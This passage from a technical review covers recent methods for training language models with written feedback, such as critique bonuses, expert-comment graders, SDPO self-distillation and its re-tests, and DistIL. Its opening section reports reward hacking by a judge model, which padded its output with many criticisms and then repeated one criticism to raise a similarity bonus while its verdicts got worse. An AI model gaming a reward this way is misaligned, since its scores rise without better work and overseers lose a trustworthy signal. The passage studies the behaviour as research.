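- A right verdict with a sufficiently similar critique gets 1 + λ, where λ is the weight of the bonus.

The similarity measure, F1, combines the share of the judge's points that match human ones (precision) with the share of human points that the judge covers (recall).

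A seven-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the reference verdicts more often than one trained without the bonus on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that average agreement rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists for the judge trained with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to 2 points than 3. The researchers also used each judge to train a chat model. Four other language models rated the answers from the chat model trained with the bonus judge better in 52% of comparisons and the other model's answers better in 39%, with ties in the rest.

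Human critiques are expensive, so most of the training pairs had none. A second model predicted the bonus for those pairs. This model stayed accurate only when the researchers kept updating it as the judge changed, as PRIME does with its scorer.

The judge also learned to exploit the comparison with human critiques. When the bonus used only recall, it listed a huge number of criticisms so that some would match. With F1, it eventually began to repeat the same criticism, possibly because repetition inflates precision. If a judge makes one sound point and one unsound one, half of its points match, but if it makes the sound point five times, five of six do. Its answers became extremely long, and its verdicts got worse while the bonus kept rising. The researchers then instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition first. The human critiques contained more information than a label,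 but the judge could raise the score computed from them without judging better.

### Getting more from a few expert comments

Human experts can judge work that no program can check, but they can't read every answer a model writes in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much a model can learn from a small number of expert comments. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for proposed AI alignment research. In place of a human expert, a stronger Claude model wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it from 0 to 100.

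A weaker grader, built from the model in training, supplied the rewards. It learned from the expert's comments in rounds:

1. The expert comments on a sample of the model's current work.
2. The grader learns from the comments, either through a better prompt or through fine-tuning.
3. The model trains against the grader's scores, and then the next round begins with fresh comments.

The researchers ended a round with the prompted graders when the expert's scores began to fall, but they updated the fine-tuned graders at fixed intervals.

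Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. The table shows how much of that improvement was achieved by training with the weaker graders, and how much less expert feedback this used.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No learning from the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt with a rubric based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
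| Fine-tuned on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, the rubric did no better than the original grader. Fine-tuning worked much better for both tasks. These results come from only one or two runs per method, and the percentages measure progress towards a Claude model's scores. The savings might be smaller with human experts, who may disagree with one another more than one model's repeated judgements do.

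A comparison on the story task tested whether learning from written critiques produces a better grader than learning from scores alone. One grader learned only to predict the expert's scores, from as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run used. When a model was trained against this grader, the expert's scores for its stories began to fall within 200 updates in every round. The grader that learned from full critiques remained useful for much longer. But the first grader output a score directly, while the second wrote out its reasoning first, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the information in the critiques.

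In another version, the grader received the expert's critique but not the score. It wrote its own assessment with access to the critique, then learned to write the same assessment without it. This worked as well as learning from critiques and scores together, and both versions recovered about 80% of the improvement. Experts who find it hard to score a story could therefore provide only a critique.

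The timing of the comments also mattered. Ye and Benton retrained the story model from the beginning with graders saved after different rounds. The first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not produce the full improvement. The second- and third-round graders did, because they had also learned from stories the model wrote after being trained to score well with an earlier grader.

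## Can a model turn feedback into credit for each token by judging its own work?

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for turning text feedback into separate credit for each token. SDPO needs no second model, because the model being trained rescores its own answer after seeing the feedback.

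### Scoring an answer with hindsight

In SDPO, one model plays two roles. The student answers with only the question in its prompt, and the self-teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt as well. Each update works like this:

1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. A program checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed tests.
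3. A new prompt combines the question with a correct answer from the same group, if there is one, and the feedback.
4. The software puts the student's original answer after this prompt and recomputes the probability of each token. The self-teacher writes nothing.
5. Each token's advantage is ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

On-policy distillation uses the same signal, except that its teacher has more ability instead of more information. Step 4 adds little time because the software can process all tokens of a finished answer at once.

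In the paper's example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B answers with "list(range(1, n + 1))". Python's range stops just before its second argument, so this list includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n", which makes "range(1, n)" the right expression. The table shows invented probabilities for what follows the n and, for simplicity, treats "+ 1" as one token.

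| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| + 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| ) | 0.05 | 0.90 | +2.89 |

The feedback hardly changes the probability of the function's name or the word "return", so these tokens' advantages are close to zero. GRPO would have penalized them as much as the "+ 1". SDPO also makes the closing bracket more likely, although the student never wrote it, because it calculates advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position. In the real example, Qwen3-8B's probabilities changed mainly at the faulty part of the range, even though the feedback contained no corrected program.

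The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so errors can compound. When Hübotter and colleagues updated the two together, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on their programming problems peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with the self-teacher frozen at its starting weights and 49.3% when it used a slow-moving average of the student's weights.

### The original results

LiveCodeBench v6 is a set of 131 competitive programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

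To separate the effect of the feedback from that of dense credit, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same credit. This version still clearly beat GRPO. Giving separate credit to one token at each position worked better, and giving it to the 100 most likely tokens at each position worked best. Both the information in the feedback and the denser credit contributed to the gain.

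Combining the two sources of feedback also worked better than using either alone. After 60 updates, accuracy was 39.9% with only the program's output, 42.6% with only a correct answer from the group, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to repeat that attempt.

SDPO can also work without text feedback. On science questions and tool-use tasks, it used a correct answer from the group as feedback on the failed ones. Accuracy averaged 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model chose the right option in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong one.

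SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B, and worse with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Testing on new problems

Nine months later, *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the programming experiments had trained and tested on the same problems. Hübotter and colleagues had hidden half of each problem's test cases during training, but the model had practised on every problem. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 updates, averaged over four runs.

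| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The two papers' numbers are compatible. After 80 updates, about as long as the original runs, the re-test's Qwen3-8B scored 48.6% with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO on its training problems. The original scores were close, at 48.8% and 41.2%. On new problems at the same point, SDPO scored 30.1% and GRPO 33.3%. Hidden test cases don't show this difference between training problems and new ones, because all of a problem's tests check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them usually passes the rest.

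The length of training also favoured SDPO, because it learned faster at first and then slowed down. GRPO overtook it on the training problems after about 160 updates with both Qwen models, but not with Olmo.

The original 48.8% therefore measures how quickly SDPO learns to solve a fixed set of problems. Hübotter and colleagues also compared it with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but the two scores are not directly comparable because their model had trained on the test problems. The experiments on answer-level credit, types of feedback and model size used the same problems, so they show what helps a model fit its training problems, which may not make it better at programming.

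One of the original experiments is unaffected, because its aim was to solve the question the model trains on. Hübotter and colleagues took nine questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and applied SDPO to one question at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt.

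The re-test is also limited because each model trained on only about 65 problems, which makes memorizing easy. SDPO might generalize better if trained on thousands. GRPO, trained on the same problems as SDPO, also improved far more on them (by about 25 points with Qwen3-8B) than on new ones, but it still made some progress on the new ones.

### Losses in other subjects

The science and tool-use experiments used separate training and test questions, but both sets came from the same subject. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time, then tested it on all five.

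| Trained on | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, change in other subjects | GRPO, change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

After 200 updates, models trained with SDPO averaged 66.1% on the subject they were trained on, and those trained with GRPO averaged 67.0%. The original comparison was more favourable to SDPO, partly because it used each run's best score within five hours. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO made the model worse at the other subjects. After training on physics, its tool-use accuracy fell from 57.9% to 12.5% on average, though this varied widely between runs.

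### Does the update lead towards higher reward?

In theory, matching a teacher can be equivalent to reinforcement learning. Let R be the reward of an answer y, and suppose the teacher were the following ideal policy, where β sets how strongly it favours good answers and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Then log(π/π*) = log Z − R/β. Since ∇ log π averages to zero, the constant log Z drops out of the gradient:

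∇ KL(π‖π*) = E[(log Z − R/β) · ∇ log π] = −∇E[R] / β

Reducing the divergence from this teacher therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises the average reward. A real self-teacher may not resemble the ideal one, so Adhinarta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the real teacher's update and the GRPO update calculated on held-out problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. A small enough step raises the reward on the held-out problems only if its similarity to the true gradient is positive.

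| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's updates were nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's were much noisier. Dense credit thus reduced noise, as its supporters promise, but its updates did not reliably move the model in a direction that helps on new problems. Using GRPO to estimate the reference may favour GRPO somewhat, and the measurement covers only the first step from the untrained model. Some methods with negative similarity still produced large gains over a full training run.

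### How much does the worked solution contribute?

One of those methods is On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which other researchers proposed within days of SDPO. Its self-teacher is given a worked solution instead of feedback and stays frozen at the starting weights (Robert and Qader, 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers*). OPSD needs one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each in the original comparison. But when both methods have the same budget, an OPSD update takes almost twice as long as a GRPO update (20.6 versus 11.2 seconds for Qwen3-8B).

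The original OPSD experiments used Qwen3 models, which have an optional "thinking" mode that produces long reasoning before the answer. The teacher had this mode on and the student had it off, so the teacher could have been a better guide because of the solution in its prompt or simply because of the mode. Adhinarta and colleagues separated these two effects. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. Its accuracy before training was 19.3%.

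| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Nothing | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the thinking mode. The students had learned to reason at length even with the mode off, and many of their answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker. With thinking on during the test, OPSD raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only about 2 points, and removing the solution made no difference.

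Qiu and Agarwal (2026) at Meta reached the same conclusion in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. When they paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, the student scored higher if the teacher was not given the solution, by 15.2 points for a four-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for an eight-billion-parameter one.

### Why a better-informed teacher can be a poor guide

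The solution in the teacher's prompt is privileged information, which the student won't have in use. Suppose it shows that the baker's profit is $21. The teacher may then give "21" a high probability before any calculation in the answer supports it. The student can copy this only by memorizing that this question goes with 21. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe this problem, called leakage, as a positive mutual information:

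I(next token; solution | question, text so far) > 0

The solution helps predict the teacher's next token even when the question and the text so far are known, so a student that doesn't see the solution cannot match the teacher exactly. Early in training, the student gains from guidance that applies to many problems. Once it has learned this guidance, its remaining differences from the teacher come mostly from individual solutions, so accuracy peaks and then declines. This could explain why SDPO improved on its training problems but not on new ones.

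A model with the solution in its prompt also tends not to write "wait", "hmm" or "perhaps". Adhinarta and colleagues cite several studies in which matching such a teacher suppressed both these expressions of doubt and the student's tendency to go back and correct mistakes. Losing the doubts helps when they only repeat, as in the 5,549-token chemistry answer. But models that reason at length rely on noticing mistakes as they go, and Robert and Qader report losses of up to 17% when such models train by self-distillation.

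A third explanation is that the teacher can use a solution without recognizing where the student went wrong. Qiu and Agarwal selected problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times. Given the solution, it solved 58.6% of them, up from 0% without it. When it continued from a partial answer containing a mistake, the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%. But models of three sizes, asked whether partial answers were correct so far, flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the wrong ones, even with the solution in the prompt. A model can recover from a mistake by solving the problem again from the supplied solution, without finding the mistake.

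### Critiques that point to the error

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that finding an error requires reasoning. A model has to compare the student's answer with the solution, which may use a different method, and a scoring teacher never writes out this comparison. They propose that a critic first write a short critique that quotes each faulty sentence and explains why it is wrong. The self-teacher then scores the answer with this critique in its prompt instead of the solution.

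To test this, they marked the mistakes in wrong answers. For the 20 tokens after the first mistake, they measured how much the extra information changed the teacher's probabilities and whether it lowered the probability of what the student had written. The table shows both measurements for Qwen3-1.7B on difficult mathematics problems, in standard deviations relative to error-free parts of the same answer. If the credit is useful, the first column should be positive and the second negative.

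| Added to the teacher's prompt | Change in the teacher's probabilities | Change for the student's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.78 | −0.54 |

With only the solution, the teacher hardly reacted to the error and, if anything, assigned a higher probability to the student's text after it. The critics had the same solution, so the improvement came from writing out the comparison. GPT-5.2 also helped confirm which sentences counted as errors, which may make its critiques look better than they are. But the same broad pattern appeared on errors that people had marked in ProcessBench.

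Good critiques also brought back expressions of doubt where they were useful. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the teacher's preferred next token at 23.9% of positions after an error, compared with 7.7% elsewhere. When the teacher had the solution instead of a critique, the rate was 4.9% both after errors and elsewhere.

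But small models are much worse critics. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage near a marked error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own.

### Using the teacher only to scale GRPO's credit

Another remedy, a method called RLSD, uses the checked outcome to determine whether tokens become more or less likely. The self-teacher sets only the size of each token's share of GRPO's credit. In the baker example, GRPO gives every token of a wrong answer −0.25. With invented weights of 2 for the $34 and 0.8 for the sound steps, those tokens would get −0.50 and −0.20. The sound steps still get negative credit, but a teacher influenced by the solution can't reverse the direction of the update.

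RLCSD is a variant that compares the teacher's scores after seeing a correct answer with its scores after seeing a wrong one. This removes effects that any solution in the prompt would have, such as a more confident style. Maniparambil and colleagues tested RLCSD with and without critiques by training Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 knights-and-knaves puzzles with 4 to 8 characters. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with 9 to 11 characters.

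| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
| GRPO with GPT-5-mini's critiques | 56.4% |
| RLCSD | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with the model's own critiques | 59.3% |
| RLCSD with GPT-5-mini's critiques | 60.6% |

Adding either the scaled credit or the critiques to GRPO raised its score by nearly 6 points, and adding both raised it by almost 10. Generating the model's own critiques took only 6% of the training time. The test had 300 puzzles of one kind, so differences of 3 or 4 points may be partly due to chance. But the puzzles were new and harder, so the experiment is better evidence of learning than SDPO's original programming scores.

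Scaling GRPO's credit does nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. In a small pilot, Maniparambil and colleagues used the critique-based signal itself as the advantage in such groups. They tested it on four 16-person puzzles that a model had failed in 64 attempts. GRPO solved one of them by chance, and the new method solved two of the other three. They ran each method only once.

DemoPSD, the method of Li, Shi and colleagues, reduces the teacher's influence where it differs most from the student. The student trains towards a blend of the two:

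target ∝ teacher^(1−α) · student^α

The weight α rises with the disagreement at each token. On science questions, this improved accuracy by up to 4.2% and kept more variety in the answers than SDPO did. On a separate science test, SDPO's accuracy gradually declined while DemoPSD's held steady. The weakness is that the disagreement may be large because the teacher is right. In the Python example, the closing bracket has a probability of 0.05 under the student and 0.90 under the teacher, but with α at 0.5, the target is only 0.41.

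### Distributional DAgger

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that a small step that reduces SDPO's basic loss, the reverse KL divergence between the student and its teacher, can lower the student's reward even if the teacher is better. The table shows an invented example with three possible answers and two idealized steps, both of size 0.1.

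| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a step with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.140 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.348 | 0.315 |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.390 | 0.413 |

Reverse KL depends on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. The student is 12 times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, so the step sharply lowers the student's probability of giving it. More of the freed probability goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one.

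The new method, DistIL, minimizes the forward cross-entropy instead:

−Σ teacher(token) · log student(token)

An idealized step on this loss moves each probability a tenth of the way from the student's to the teacher's, so the average reward also moves a tenth of the way. The approach is named after DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert shows the learner what to do in situations the learner reached by itself. DistIL also gives each token some of the blame for later disagreements in the answer. SDPO's update leaves this out, so it can miss an early choice that causes problems only later.

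On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. The test questions were new but came from the subject the model was trained on, so the scores don't show whether DistIL avoids SDPO's losses in other subjects. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. This experiment follows SDPO's programming set-up, so the objection about training and testing on the same problems also seems to apply.

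A mathematics experiment is more informative because its training and test problems came from different sources. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 738 problems so hard that GRPO had no correct answers to learn from, so it left the models unchanged. Given worked solutions, DistIL scored highest on most of the tests. On AIME 2025, it beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

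The mathematical guarantee assumes a teacher with a higher average reward, but a teacher can meet this condition by copying the solution from its prompt. Moving towards that teacher would raise the student's reward on the training problems even if the student learned nothing else.

### Dense credit from one bit

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, avoid worked solutions altogether. Their teacher sees only the student's answer and whether it was correct. An ordinary model makes poor use of this information. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct revised its AIME answers after being shown whether they were right, its accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. The method therefore teaches revision first:

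1. The model answers a question, and a program checks the result.
2. After a wrong answer, the prompt continues with "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right one, it continues with "Let me rephrase the above solution." The model then writes a second answer.
3. The researchers keep about 6,000 examples with correct second answers. The model trains both to write the revision after seeing the first attempt and to write the whole sequence from the question alone.
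4. In a second phase, the student writes one answer per question. A frozen copy of the model from step 3 sees that answer and the matching phrase, then scores every token. The student trains to match its probabilities.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks. All methods used the same training questions and a similar number of generated answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
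|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| First phase only | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

The test questions were separate from the training questions, so memorizing can't explain these gains, though it can explain SDPO's. But 7.8 of Qwen's 10.5 points and 9.2 of Olmo's 10.4 came from the first phase, in which the model imitates its own successful corrections and gets no token-level credit from a self-teacher. The second phase brought only marginal gains without the first. When it followed the first phase, its dense signal also cut the length of answers by about half. He and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO might improve with more passes through the data.

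For wrong answers, the teacher's signal was concentrated on a few tokens. In one geometry solution, it discouraged a faulty argument from symmetry and favoured a correct one that used coordinates. This is encouraging, but a signal can also be concentrated on the wrong tokens, and one example can't show how often that happens. Locating errors should be harder in models that think at length, because false starts and partial corrections are a normal part of how they solve problems. When He and colleagues applied an earlier self-distillation method to Qwen3-4B with thinking on, its scores on competition mathematics fell.
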